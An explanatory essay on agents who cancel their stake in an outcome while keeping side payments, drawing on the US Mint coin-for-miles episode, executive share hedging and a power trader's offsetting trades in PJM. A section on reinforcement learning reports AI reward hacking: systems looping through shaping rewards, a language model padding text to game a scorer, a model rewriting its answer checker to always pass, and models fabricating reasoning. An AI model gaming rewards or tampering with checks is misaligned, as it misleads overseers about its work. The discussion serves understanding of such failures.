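# When agents hedge away the intended outcome and keep the bonus

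## How a bonus can outlive the stake it came with

When governments, employers or software engineers need someone else to bring about a result, they often give that party a stake, meaning a payment that rises when the result is good and falls when it is bad. Many schemes add a bonus for taking part. The reward designer (economists say "the principal") sets the payment rule, and the agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system, works under it. The tracked outcome is the result that the designer wants the agent to care about. Sometimes the agent can cancel the stake and still collect the bonus. The designer is then paying only for participation, because the agent has little or nothing to gain or lose from the tracked outcome. This state is known as decoupling.

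### Dollar coins and airline miles

On 11 June 2008 the United States Mint began a scheme with this weakness, selling Presidential $1 coins directly to shops, banks and the public. Most Americans prefer the one-dollar note to the coin, and the Presidential $1 Coin Act of 2005 had called for removing barriers to the coin's circulation. The Mint offered boxes of 250 coins at face value with free delivery, up to two boxes of each presidential design, according to its launch notice, *United States Mint Introduces New Program to Ship Presidential $1 Coins* (2008). It set no limit on another dollar coin, which shows the Shoshone guide Sacagawea, and it took credit cards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Mint blocks frequent fliers' scheme to collect easy miles*.

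Many credit cards pay airline miles on every dollar spent. Travellers used these cards to buy thousands of coins from the U.S. Mint, deposited the coins at a bank and used the money to pay off the card. They kept the miles and lost nothing except the time and expense of driving to the bank. One New Jersey consultant ordered 15,000 coins and never unrolled them, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in The E-Sylum's *Wall Street Journal Reports U.S. Mint Credit Card Reward Scam* (2009). A retired woman in San Diego earned 10,000 miles by buying $10,000 of coins. The twenty largest customers bought between $219,000 and $696,000 worth, a Mint spokesman told reporters for NPR's *How Frequent Fliers Exploit A Government Program To Get Free Trips* (2011). The scheme came to light when banks reported that coins were arriving still in their Mint boxes.

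It is hard to say how much of the programme went to mile collectors. In late 2009 the Mint put it at fewer than 1% of some 40,000 orders, but that count doesn't reflect the size of the orders. Even at the bottom of the range that NPR reported, twenty customers would have taken about $4.4 million of coins, over 3% of the $130 million the programme had issued by then (if the purchases fell in the same period). Orders for the Sacagawea coin dropped after the Mint began to act, from 88.7 million in 2009 to 52 million in 2010 by NPR's figures. The Federal Reserve's *2011 Report to the Congress on the Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2011) gives $121 million and $47 million for the same years. Both sets of figures show a fall, but neither separates mile collectors from people who lost interest.

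Most of the coins did not circulate. Buyers deposited them, and local banks passed them on to the Federal Reserve, which found that nearly 60% of all the Sacagawea coins issued under the newer Native American design had come back. By May 2011 it held over $1.2 billion in dollar coins and was preparing to spend about $650,000 on a new storage facility in Dallas. Most of that stockpile built up because the law required the Mint to keep striking coins that few people wanted. Direct shipments of every kind, including those to the travellers, came to only about $244 million by June 2011.

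The Mint tried several fixes. It wrote to about 75 large buyers and barred about 20 who could not explain their purchases. Some of those who replied ran coin-operated laundromats and needed the coins. The Mint also announced that card companies would treat the purchases as cash advances, which normally earn no miles, but the coin writer Zielinski says in *Why impose $12.50 Direct Ship fee?* that this never happened. The Mint then limited buyers to 1,000 coins every ten days and required them to agree to the purpose of the programme. The limit still allowed about 36,000 miles a year at a mile per dollar, and one travel blogger told NPR in July 2011 that he was ordering the maximum.

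On 22 July 2011 the Mint stopped taking credit and debit cards for the coins. In a statement quoted in CoinNews' *US Mint Eliminates Credit Card Purchases in $1 Coin Direct Ship Program* (2011), it said the earlier measures had removed much of the misuse but that "some abuse still exists". The Mint called the practice "a clear abuse and misuse of the program", as VendingMarketWatch's *U.S. Mint Ends Credit And Debit Card Purchases For Direct Ship* (2011) reported, but never suggested that the buyers had broken the law. In November it added a charge of $12.50 a box, and it closed the programme in early 2012, as the Federal Reserve's *Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2025) records.

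### The arithmetic of a cancelled stake

Write Y for the tracked outcome, s for the size of the agent's stake in it, B for the side payments (bonuses, rebates, miles, anything that comes for taking part whatever the outcome) and C for the agent's costs. The agent's total payoff is then

sY + B − C

If Y rises by one unit, the payoff rises by s, so s is the agent's exposure. A hedge is a position that gains when another loses. Suppose the agent sells h units of its exposure to somebody else at a fixed price p per unit and pays a fee k for the deal. The payoff becomes

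(s − h)Y + hp + B − C − k

The difference s − h is the net exposure. When h equals s, Y drops out of the sum and B is still there.

The coin buyers fit this form fairly well, except that the Mint never wrote a stake into any contract. It assumed that people who had paid $250 for a box of coins would want to spend them. A buyer who could get value from the coins only by spending them would have cared whether shops took them. But the bank credited $250 for the box whether or not anybody ever used a dollar coin again, so the buyer's net exposure was zero and the bonus, B, was 250 miles.

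Decoupling is better than staying out of a programme when B exceeds the cost of cancelling the stake. At an assumed value of one cent a mile, a box of coins earned its buyer $2.50, minus a share of the cost of a car trip, which was split among as many boxes as fitted in the boot. Delivery cost the Mint about $3 a box, more than the traveller gained. The later charge of $12.50 a box comes to five cents a coin. Had the Mint imposed it in 2008, the scheme would have lost money for anyone who valued a mile at less than five cents, but laundromats would have paid the charge too. By the time it was introduced, the ban on cards had already removed the miles, so Zielinski's complaint that it fell only on legitimate users was reasonable.

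An agent can lose its incentive to work long before its net exposure reaches zero. Suppose a project pays its manager 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, plus a bonus of 10 for signing up. Hard work costs the manager 20 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%. Without a hedge, the work adds 40 to the manager's expected payoff, so it is worth doing. If the manager sells 60 of the 100 to an outsider, the work adds only 16 and still costs 20. A manager who counts only money will then stop working, despite still holding 40 of the stake. In this example, the incentive fails whenever the manager keeps less than 50.

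Whether the manager hedges also depends on the price. An outsider who foresees that the manager will stop working pays no more than 30 for the whole stake. That leaves the manager with at most 40 including the bonus, against 60 from keeping the stake and working. An outsider who expects the work to continue might pay 70, which would leave the manager with 80. An agent with a valuable stake will therefore tend to cancel it if the buyer is badly informed, or if the agent dislikes risk enough to accept a poor price. The bonus doesn't affect that choice, because the agent receives it either way.

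The bonus influences the decision to sign up. Someone who cannot improve the project's odds at all can still buy the stake for 30, sell it for 30, pay a fee of 4 and keep 6 of the bonus, as many times as the rules allow. A side payment that people keep after hedging therefore attracts those who have no interest in the tracked outcome. The Mint, for example, shipped hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of coins to people who had no use for them.

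### Three routes to zero exposure

Agents can bring their net exposure close to zero in three ways:

- **Offsetting the stake with an outsider.** An executive who holds company shares can sign a contract with a bank that gains value when the shares fall. The coin buyers took this route as well, with a local bank as the outsider.
- **Taking opposite positions inside the programme.** A trader sells electricity and buys the same amount back, and both trades count towards a payment for volume. The agent needs no outside partner to carry the risk, and it may collect B twice.
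- **Keeping the outcome from being scored.** A learning system circles through states that pay points and never reaches the finish. On paper s is untouched, but no result ever arrives for it to multiply.

Explaining the last route requires some terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The current layout of the grid is the state, and each step the agent takes is an action. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, which in this world is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions,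 "a mapping from states to actions" in the words of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Adding up rewards over time also requires choosing a discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how late it comes. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A low γ makes the agent favour immediate rewards and a high one gives distant rewards more weight, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. A reward of 100 that arrives after twenty steps counts for about 82 when γ is 0.99 and about 12 when γ is 0.9.

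Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards for intermediate progress, because a system rewarded only at the end may search for a long time before it finds a reward. In the payoff formula, the reward for finishing the task is sY and the shaping rewards are B. The training procedure adds them into a single total that doesn't distinguish the part the designer cared about from the rest.

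### What sets decoupling apart

Researchers use "reward hacking" for many kinds of failure in which a system earns high measured reward without doing what the designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy, the reward the system receives, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Decoupling meets this definition, but so does nearly everything else. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant. A designer therefore needs to know how a particular hack works to know what to repair.

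In ordinary proxy gaming, the measure leaves something out. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three rooms of equal worth but is rewarded only for the attic, so it earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both of the other rooms. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from eleven public datasets, gives the example of a language model that pads a recommendation letter with superlatives because the letter is scored partly on its count of positive words. A better measure would fix both cases, but it would not fix decoupling, where the measure of Y may be perfect and the payment on it exactly as promised. The problem in decoupling is the offsetting hedge that the agent has added.

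Tampering is interference with the reward process. In another example from Quan and colleagues, a model that has access to the file checking its answers rewrites the check so that it always passes. The coin buyers did not tamper, and neither does a trader whose purchases and sales are all real and correctly recorded. Keeping an outcome from being scored is closer to tampering. An agent that switches off the scorer has tampered with it, but one that leaves the scorer alone and never gives it a finished result has not. Skalse and colleagues call the usual distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", but it is still useful in practice because securing the scorer stops the first agent and has no effect on the second.

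*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoupling" in a different sense. Its term "process-outcome decoupling" describes a model that guesses the right answer and makes up the reasoning. The answer still earns the reward, but the stated reasoning didn't produce it.

Much hedging is harmless, and banning all of it would do damage. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu (2022), in *Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, discuss an oil driller whose profit depends on the decision to drill, the amount of oil in the ground and the price of crude. Airline shares tend to move against the oil price, so a position tied to them can offset losses when the price falls. The driller can't influence the world oil price, and with that risk hedged, profit still depends on the driller's choice of where to drill. A hedge becomes a problem for the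 reward designer when it shrinks the part of the payoff that depends on the agent's own conduct.

A result in the same paper limits how far financial terms apply to machines. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu measure the value of a hedge by how much it helps to balance the uncertainty an agent already faces. They prove that this value is always zero for a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average payoff and not about its spread. Most reinforcement learning models are risk-neutral. Such a system gains nothing from a smoother payoff, and it usually has no bank or trading partner to sell its exposure to. If it collects side payments while having no stake in the tracked outcome, that is because this behaviour scored higher on average. Some of the best-known AI cases are therefore hedges only by analogy, since the system keeps collecting the bonus with almost no net exposure, but nobody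 has taken the other side of a trade.

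## Hedging performance pay with outside parties

A company executive can transfer the risk in their performance pay to an outside party, which a learning system can seldom do. Large American companies pay their top managers mostly in shares and share options, so a fall in the share price costs the managers money. Investment banks sell contracts that cover some or all of this loss. The executive usually still owns the shares, votes them and collects the dividends, and also keeps the salary and any signing bonus.

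One of these contracts, signed in 1994, helped to start the business. Lorne Weil, the chief executive of the betting-systems company Autotote, placed 500,000 shares worth $13.4 million with Bankers Trust, according to *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009). The bank kept any gain in the share price, bore any loss and paid Weil a return linked to interest rates. The stated purpose was to diversify Weil's wealth. Autotote's shares then fell 20%, which would have cost Weil about $2.7 million without the contract.

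### Swaps, collars and prepaid forwards

Weil's contract was an equity swap, in which the executive gives the bank the return on the shares and receives the return on something else, such as a loan or a stock index.

In a zero-cost collar, the executive buys the right to sell the shares to a bank at a floor price, and sells the bank the right to buy them at a higher price, the cap. The two options cost the same, so no money changes hands at the start.

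In a prepaid variable forward, the bank pays the executive cash upfront, typically 80% to 90% of the shares' value, and the executive promises to deliver shares later. If the share price ends at or below a floor, the executive delivers all of the shares. If it ends higher, the executive delivers fewer and keeps the gain up to a cap. The bank gets some or all of the gain beyond the cap.

The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what an executive's holding of 10,000 shares, initially trading at $100, brings in after three years. The collar has a floor of $90 and a cap of $140. The forward pays $85 a share in advance, with a floor of $100 and a cap of $130, and the bank takes everything above the cap. These floors and caps are close to the medians in the contracts that Bettis and colleagues collected. The table excludes fees, dividends and interest.

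| Final share price | $60 | $100 | $120 | $160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Collar | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Prepaid forward | 850 | 850 | 1,050 | 1,150 |
| Swap for fixed interest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the swap brings net exposure to zero at every price. The collar leaves exposure unchanged between $90 and $140 and removes it outside that range. If the shares have dropped to $60, an executive with this collar gains nothing by getting them back to $80, although the shareholders would gain a great deal. The forward removes all exposure below $100 and provides $850,000 to spend or invest elsewhere.

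Tax law has influenced which contract executives choose. Until 1997 a swap let them shed the risk of their shares without paying the capital gains tax due on a sale. Congress then began to treat swaps as sales. A collar with a wide enough gap between floor and cap still escaped the tax, and executives moved to collars and later to forwards. (Some other tax rules put a number on the risk an owner has to keep.)

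### How much effort a hedge removes

Let Y be the company's performance, and suppose that each unit of effort e raises its expected value by one. The executive receives f + bY, where f is fixed pay and b is the stake. Effort costs the executive ce²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last. The expected payoff is

f + be − ce²/2

One more unit of effort brings in b and costs ce. The executive therefore stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c.

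Now let the executive sell a fraction h of the stake for a fixed price p. The expected payoff becomes

f + p + b(1 − h)e − ce²/2

and the best level of effort falls to e = b(1 − h)/c. Selling 30% of the stake cuts effort by 30%, and selling all of it cuts effort to zero. Neither f nor p appears in the answer, so a larger salary or a better price for the hedge does nothing to restore the effort. When a manager can only work or not work, as in the earlier example, selling a small part of the stake may change nothing. When effort can vary, the first share sold already reduces it.

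As with the project manager earlier, whether the sale is worthwhile depends on what the buyer expects. Suppose a claim pays $100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that $20 of effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The agent's expected payoffs are:

- keep the claim and work: $90 − $20 = $70
- keep the claim and shirk: $50
- sell the claim for $90 and shirk: $90
- sell the claim for $50 and shirk: $50

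A buyer who pays $90 for the claim expects the agent to keep working, and loses $40 when the agent stops. If the buyer foresees the shirking, they offer only $50, which a risk-neutral agent turns down. A risk-averse agent might accept, because keeping the claim and working carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $20.

If the agent sells $40 of the $100 claim to a bank for $36 and keeps the other $60, the agent may still find it worth working. The expected payoff is still $70, and failure now leaves the agent $16 ahead. But suppose the agent then sells the remaining $60 to a second bank, which knows everything and pays only $30. The agent now has a certain $66 without working, which a sufficiently cautious person will prefer to a risky $70. The first bank has paid $36 for a claim worth $20. Had it expected the second sale, it would have offered only $20.

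Çelen and Özertürk (2006), in *Implications of Executive Hedge Markets for Firm Value Maximization*, reach a similar result in a general model. If an executive can sign only one swap, the bank prices in the executive's reduced effort, the company adjusts the pay contract, and effort ends up where it would have been without swaps. If nobody can stop the executive from signing more swaps, the executive signs none when risk and the executive's dislike of it are both low, but sells the whole stake and stops making an effort when they are high.

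How much would an executive sell to a single, well-informed bank? Dye and Sridhar (2016), in *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk through Investment Banks*, work this out. Let r measure the executive's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of Y. If the bank charges a fair price, the executive keeps the fraction

1/(1 + rcσ²)

of the stake and sells the rest. With r at zero the executive sells nothing, as in the $100 example. With rcσ² at 0.5 the executive sells a third.

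A company that expects the executive to hedge will grant a bigger stake. In the same example it sets b at 1, and the executive keeps two-thirds of that, which is the stake the company would have chosen if hedging were impossible. The hedge then changes nothing, except that anyone who reads the pay contract will think the executive has 50% more at stake than they really do. If the bank charges more than a fair price, the company loses, because it has to pay the executive enough to cover the bank's margin. Under Dye and Sridhar's formulas, a 10% margin lowers the company's value by about 6%. A company that fails to anticipate the hedge gets less effort than it paid for.

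### What executives have done

Insiders (executives, directors and large shareholders) who hedge tend to hedge a sizeable part of their shares, though rarely all of them. Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001), in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, studied 89 collars and swaps from 1996 to 1998, mostly signed by high-ranking insiders. The contracts cut the insiders' effective ownership by about 25% on average.

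The 2009 study is much larger, covering 2,010 transactions by 1,181 people at 911 companies between 1996 and 2006. Besides collars, forwards and swaps, it includes exchange funds, in which insiders from many companies pool their shares and each receives a stake in the pool. The returns below are measured over 250 trading days against companies of similar size in the same industry.

| Contract | Share of holding hedged | Return before the hedge | Return after the hedge |
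|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Insiders hedged after their company's shares had done well, as one would expect of people who suddenly had too much of their wealth in one company. The falls in share price after collars and forwards are harder to explain as simple caution. Bettis and colleagues think that some of these insiders knew bad news was coming. Companies whose executives had signed collars or forwards were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to restate their earnings. Share prices did not fall after insiders used exchange funds, which take months to assemble and are a poor way to act ahead of bad news.

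The same figures could also reflect reduced effort. Insiders hedged about three times as much of their holdings with collars and forwards as with exchange funds, so collars and forwards should have weakened their incentives more. We can't tell from the returns whether an executive foresaw trouble or stopped trying to prevent it. I think foresight is more likely, since a 22% fall within a year seems a lot to blame on reduced effort by someone who still held more than two-thirds of the stake.

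Some of the hedges can't have done much harm. Alan Hassenfeld hedged over a million Hasbro shares after retiring as the toy company's chairman, citing diversification and charitable pledges among his reasons. Outside shareholders who owned at least 10% of a company, and who may have no part in running it, accounted for 58% of the swaps.

These counts are probably too low. The hedges appear in a part of insiders' trading reports that fewer people read, often in footnotes, and until June 2003 insiders could file on paper. An earlier team that searched electronic filings found 74 prepaid forwards for 1996 to 2002. Bettis and colleagues, whose data supplier had searched the paper filings by hand, found 444.

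When a company grants an executive new shares that can't yet be sold, the executive can also offset them without a bank by selling the same number of old shares. Colonnello, Curatola and Xia (2022), in *Trading Away Incentives*, looked for this among 32,229 executives at 3,632 US companies from 1992 to 2020. For every 1,000 restricted shares granted, an executive's total holding rose by only about 200. For every 1,000 options that executives turned into shares, the total rose by 50 to 59. Executives did not offset grants of new options in this way.

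This offsetting slows the growth of the chief executive's stake but doesn't stop it. The average chief executive owned 0.33% of the company when appointed and about 1.22% after ten years, not counting options. In the eighth year of tenure, sales reduced the average chief executive's ownership by around 11%, or $14.4 million. Colonnello and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. They also found little sign that executives sold to diversify, since those with the most wealth tied up in the company did not consistently offset the most. Tax and the wish for cash may be stronger motives.

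Researchers have also studied whether access to hedging changes how a company behaves. Between 2003 and 2016, US companies whose executives had more opportunity to hedge tended to score lower on social responsibility ratings. Researchers judged this opportunity by trading in options on the company's shares. The link was weaker where companies restricted insiders' trading in such options. The evidence is indirect because it covers the opportunity to hedge rather than actual hedges. Companies with heavily traded options may also differ from others in many ways.

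### Hedging in the laboratory

Experiments can show hedging directly. Economists often pay volunteers both for how they do in a game and for correctly predicting what another player will do. The prediction payment is meant to draw out honest beliefs, but a cautious volunteer can use it as insurance by betting against the outcome that would pay off in the game.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested this with a game in which two players each choose X or Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X earns 16 points and the other earns 14. If they choose the same, both earn nothing. Each player also guesses the other's choice, and a confident guess earns 15 points if right and nothing if wrong. A player who chooses X and confidently guesses Y gets either 31 points or none, while one who chooses X and confidently guesses X is sure of at least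 15.

When both tasks counted towards pay, 13 of 40 volunteers (33%) picked a hedging combination. In the comparison groups, the computer chose one of the two tasks at random and paid only for that one, at double the rate, so a good result in one task could not make up for a bad result in the other. In those groups, 12 of 74 volunteers (16%) picked a hedging combination. The difference is borderline statistically significant. The volunteers' written comments afterwards are more convincing, because 15 of the 40 described the chance to hedge, compared with only 2 of the 74.

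Some volunteers who saw that they could hedge chose not to because they expected others to do so. They chose Y and bet that the other player would choose X, hoping for 29 points. The opportunity to hedge thus also distorted the answers of people who did not hedge. Some hedging combinations remained even when only one task, picked at random, was paid. A few volunteers still wanted to be certain of being right in one of the two tasks, even though this did not improve their chance of winning.

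In a second experiment, based on the prisoner's dilemma, the hedge was harder to spot and worth less. Blanco and colleagues compared two groups of 30 and found no hedging. They conclude that hedging is not a major problem in such experiments unless the opportunity is very prominent. For executives the opportunity is prominent, since banks advertise hedges and large sums depend on them.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied proper scoring rules, which are payment formulas that make honest reporting of probabilities the best strategy for a risk-neutral forecaster. Using theory and an experiment, they found that reports became distorted in complicated ways when the forecaster had money riding on the event or could hedge the forecast with another action. For example, a homeowner who is paid to forecast floods has a reason to overstate the risk, because a higher forecast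 pays more if the house floods. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the distortion comes from the forecaster's other assets.

### When hedging helps the employer

A risk-averse executive must be paid to bear risk, and much of the risk in a share price has nothing to do with the executive's work. Dye and Sridhar therefore distinguish swaps from what they call performance hedges. A swap pays out on Y, which the executive can influence, while a performance hedge pays out on something that moves with Y but that the executive cannot control, such as the oil price in the earlier driller example.

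A hedge that has a correlation of ρ with Y can reduce the variance from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²) at best. The company can then raise the executive's stake from 1/(1 + rcσ²) to 1/(1 + rcσ²(1 − ρ²)). If rcσ² is 0.5 and the hedge removes half the variance, the stake rises from 0.67 to 0.8, and effort and the company's value both rise by 20%. These figures are for a fairly priced hedge, and the benefit shrinks as the bank charges more. If the bank charges more than a fair price, the company usually does better to forbid the executive from dealing with it and to buy the hedge itself, unless the executive knows much better than the company how well the hedge works.

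In Çelen and Özertürk's model, if banks can offer a security that tracks the company's own risk closely enough, executives buy only that security and work harder than they would without any hedge. If the security tracks the risk too loosely and nobody can limit the number of swaps, they sell their whole stake and stop working. The model also suggests that executives who are forbidden to hedge may instead reduce risk inside the company, for example by turning down risky projects that would have been good for shareholders.

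Some evidence suggests that executives already hedge market-wide risk themselves. An employer could remove this risk by paying for performance relative to the stock market, but few seem to do so. Garvey and Milbourn (2004), in *Incentive Compensation When Executives Can Hedge the Market*, suggest that this is unnecessary because the average executive can get the same result in a private portfolio. If so, market-adjusted pay should be more common among people who can't easily hedge, and they found strong evidence of it for younger executives and those with less financial wealth. Such hedging leaves the executive exposed to the company's performance relative to the market, which is arguably what shareholders want to pay for. A designer who is still worried about hedging can tie pay only to risks that nobody can trade.

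*Managerial Incentives, Financial Innovation, and Risk-Management Policies* (Kim, Lee and Titman, 2025) makes a similar argument about hedging by the company itself. In its model, profit depends on the manager's effort, on luck that nobody can insure and on a market price such as that of oil. The manager knows how exposed the company is to the oil price, but the shareholders don't. When the company hedges this exposure, profit becomes a clearer signal of effort, so shareholders can pay less to induce the same effort. But a manager who is allowed to trade derivatives for the company can also gamble with them. To discourage this, the pay contract may have to penalise profits that move with the oil price in either direction, and if that is too expensive, shareholders do better to forbid the trades. The model leaves out hedging on a manager's personal account, which the paper notes financial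 firms ban or closely monitor because it could weaken effort, so the results don't support letting executives buy collars.

When weather derivatives became available in the United States, researchers could test how companies change executive pay once they can hedge. In the autumn of 2006, Washington Gas paid $2.5 million for a contract that would have paid up to $9.4 million if the winter was warm. The winter was cold, and the contract expired worthless. Armstrong, Glaeser and Huang (2016), in *Corporate Hedging and the Design of Incentive-Compensation Contracts*, compared utilities that were more and less exposed to the weather, before and after such contracts became available. At the more exposed companies, the chief executive's total pay fell, as expected if part of it had been compensation for risk. The sensitivity of the executive's shares and options to the share price also fell, by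 8.1% on average, whereas Dye and Sridhar's model predicts a larger stake once the risk is gone. Armstrong and colleagues point out that either result is possible in theory, because effort may affect the risk as well as the average outcome.

The case for hedging is much weaker for the contracts in the records of insiders' trades. These collars, forwards and swaps pay out based on the company's own share price, which the executive's stake was meant to make them care about.

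### Disclosure rules and bans

During the financial crisis, the US government required some of the banks it rescued to forbid their executives from hedging their pay. Three senators wanted to go further and wrote that hedging "takes the 'incentive' out of incentive-based compensation" (quoted in Dye and Sridhar). Congress required only disclosure, in Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The section was meant to let shareholders know whether executives could get around requirements to hold their shares for the long term, according to the legislative history quoted in Cooley's *SEC Adopts Final Hedging Disclosure Rules* (2019).

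The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, took until December 2018 to adopt the rule. Under the SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors*, a company must describe any policy it has on whether staff and directors may hedge its shares in the documents that shareholders receive before electing directors. Foreign companies that qualify as private issuers are exempt, as are registered investment companies, according to the SEC's guide to the rule. The rule does not require a company to have a hedging policy. A company without one can state that it generally permits hedging, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains.

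The European Union went further for banks. Its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires staff whose work affects a bank's risk to promise not to use personal hedges or insurance to undo the risk built into their pay. The ban relies heavily on that promise because a bank can't easily see what its staff do through accounts elsewhere.

Many US companies ban hedging voluntarily. Colonnello and colleagues read the 2019 filings of a small random sample and found that the overwhelming majority prohibited executives from hedging. They also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found no derivative hedges by the chief executives of 98 large US financial institutions at the start of the financial crisis. Bans at that time often covered only the most senior people. More than a quarter of the partners at Goldman Sachs hedged between 2007 and 2010, according to a press report that Dye and Sridhar cite.

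The rules' effectiveness is hard to judge from this evidence. A low number of reported hedges could mean that executives obey the bans, hedge without reporting it, or never had much need for derivatives. Many companies had also adopted bans before the 2018 rule, so it may have had little effect on the policies they disclosed in 2019. And a ban on derivatives doesn't stop executives from selling shares they already own. Colonnello and colleagues found that executives sold roughly 800 old shares for every 1,000 new ones.

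## Opposite trades placed to collect a volume payment

A trader can cancel a stake without a bank's help by placing an equal and opposite trade in the same market. The two trades together earn nothing, but the trader can still profit if the market pays for volume. In the summer of 2010, an electricity trader named Houlian Chen collected about $10 million this way from PJM, which runs the wholesale power market in 13 states. He traded for two companies of his own and for Powhatan Energy Fund. In 2015 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees such markets, ruled that the trades were fraud. Chen and Powhatan replied that PJM's rules had allowed the trades.

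### A bet on congestion

Electricity prices vary across PJM's territory. When a power line is full, cheap power can't reach the places beyond it, and prices there rise. PJM runs a day-ahead market, where most of the trading happens, and a real-time market, which corrects for actual demand. The price gap between two places can therefore differ between the two markets.

An up-to-congestion trade is a bet on that change, and no electricity is delivered. The trader pays the day-ahead gap between points A and B, receives the real-time gap, and states in advance the largest gap they are willing to pay. In FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2014), the enforcement staff describe a trader who offers up to $15. If the day-ahead gap is $10, PJM accepts the trade. The trader then makes $10 if the real-time gap is $20, and loses $5 if the gap is $5.

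PJM created these trades so that companies moving power across the grid could protect themselves against congestion charges, and later let purely financial traders use them too. FERC approved this because a trader who correctly expects a gap to widen will bet on it, which pushes the day-ahead gap towards the real-time one. Accurate day-ahead prices help PJM decide which power stations to run. The accuracy of those prices was the tracked outcome, and the trader's profit or loss on the gap was the stake.

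### How a refund became a payment for volume

The side payment began as a way to return surplus money. Power lines lose some electricity as heat, and the last unit sent down a line adds more to the losses than the average unit does. FERC wanted buyers to face that higher cost, so it told PJM in 2006 to charge for losses at the marginal rate. PJM then collected more than the losses cost. It couldn't refund each customer's overpayment, because that would have cancelled the effect on prices.

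At first the surplus went to wholesale buyers of power. In December 2007 a group of financial traders, led in name by Black Oak Energy, asked FERC for a share. Four other market participants objected. The PJM Power Providers Group warned that traders would pick pairs of electrically similar points, where they would face hardly any price risk, just to qualify for the refund. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative predicted that traders would take offsetting positions that made money only because of the refund. The financial traders replied that fees would make such a strategy "highly unprofitable".

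FERC rejected the traders' request in March 2008, noting that people who can profit from volume may make trades that prices alone wouldn't justify. That October it partly reversed that decision and asked PJM to consider paying everyone who contributed to the fixed costs of the grid. In September 2009 it approved PJM's plan. Each hour, PJM would divide the surplus in proportion to volume among those who delivered power to customers, those who exported it, and those who had paid for space on the power lines for their up-to-congestion trades. By June 2010 the financial traders had assured FERC six times that nobody would trade just to collect the money.

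The fee for space on the lines was too low to make the traders' assurance true. It was up to 67 cents per megawatt-hour (MWh), and other charges added 17 to 25 cents. An American home uses about one MWh of electricity a month. According to FERC's staff, the refund averaged about $1.32 per MWh at the time of Chen's trades, or about $1.85 in busy hours and 67 cents in quiet ones. Someone could have tested the assurance by comparing past refunds with the fees, as Chen later did.

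### From small bets to round trips

Chen, who has a doctorate in power engineering, began trading in PJM through his company HEEP Fund in 2007. He used historical data to forecast price gaps and kept his bids small. In 2008 and 2009, 99% of them were for 100 megawatts or less. In October 2009 he noticed refunds in his account, some for trades from as early as 2007. The refunds turned a November loss of about $30,000 into a gain of more than $400,000 for a fund he managed for the Powhatan investors.

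Chen worked out that refunds were highest in hot summers and cold winters, when the grid carried the most power. In February 2010 he began placing trades to collect them. He paired one trade, from Mt. Storm to the border with the neighbouring Midwest grid, with another from that border to Greenland Gap. Prices at Mt. Storm and Greenland Gap usually moved together, so the pair carried little risk. That month the investors' fund lost $382,853 before counting $646,993 in refunds. Chen told Kevin Gates, one of the investors, that the refund had made some trades nearly risk-free.

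The investors set up Powhatan in March, and Chen agreed to trade 20 megawatts for Powhatan for every megawatt he traded for HEEP Fund. On 30 May, two days after he started, the price gap between the two places, which averaged 17 cents, jumped above $50. The opposite trades no longer offset each other and lost over $176,000, even after the refund.

From 1 June Chen used the same two points in both directions. Let D be the day-ahead gap from A to B, R the real-time gap and q the number of MWh. The trade from A to B makes q(R − D), and the trade from B to A makes q(D − R). Together they make

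q(R − D) + q(D − R) = 0

whatever happens to prices. Chen was left with the refund minus the fees.

A pair of 1 MWh trades cost Chen roughly $1.10 at most. PJM charged up to 67 cents for space on the lines in one direction and nothing for the return to the Midwest border, and he typically paid 20 to 22 cents in other charges on each trade. A trade could earn a refund only if he paid for space on the lines, so probably only one trade in each pair earned one. He would then have made about 75 cents per pair in a busy hour and lost money in a quiet one, so he still had to choose his hours. The totals are consistent with one refund per pair. Chen reserved more than 16.5 million MWh and collected about $10.16 million, or a little over 60 cents per MWh, slightly less than half the average refund.

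PJM told investigators that Chen requested almost 9 million MWh in July, 44 times the average for a company. He made about 12,000 round trips, and PJM never accepted one half of a pair while rejecting the other. In mid-July, without telling the investors, he started trading through a second company, CU Fund, which had no agreement with Powhatan and let him keep all the proceeds.

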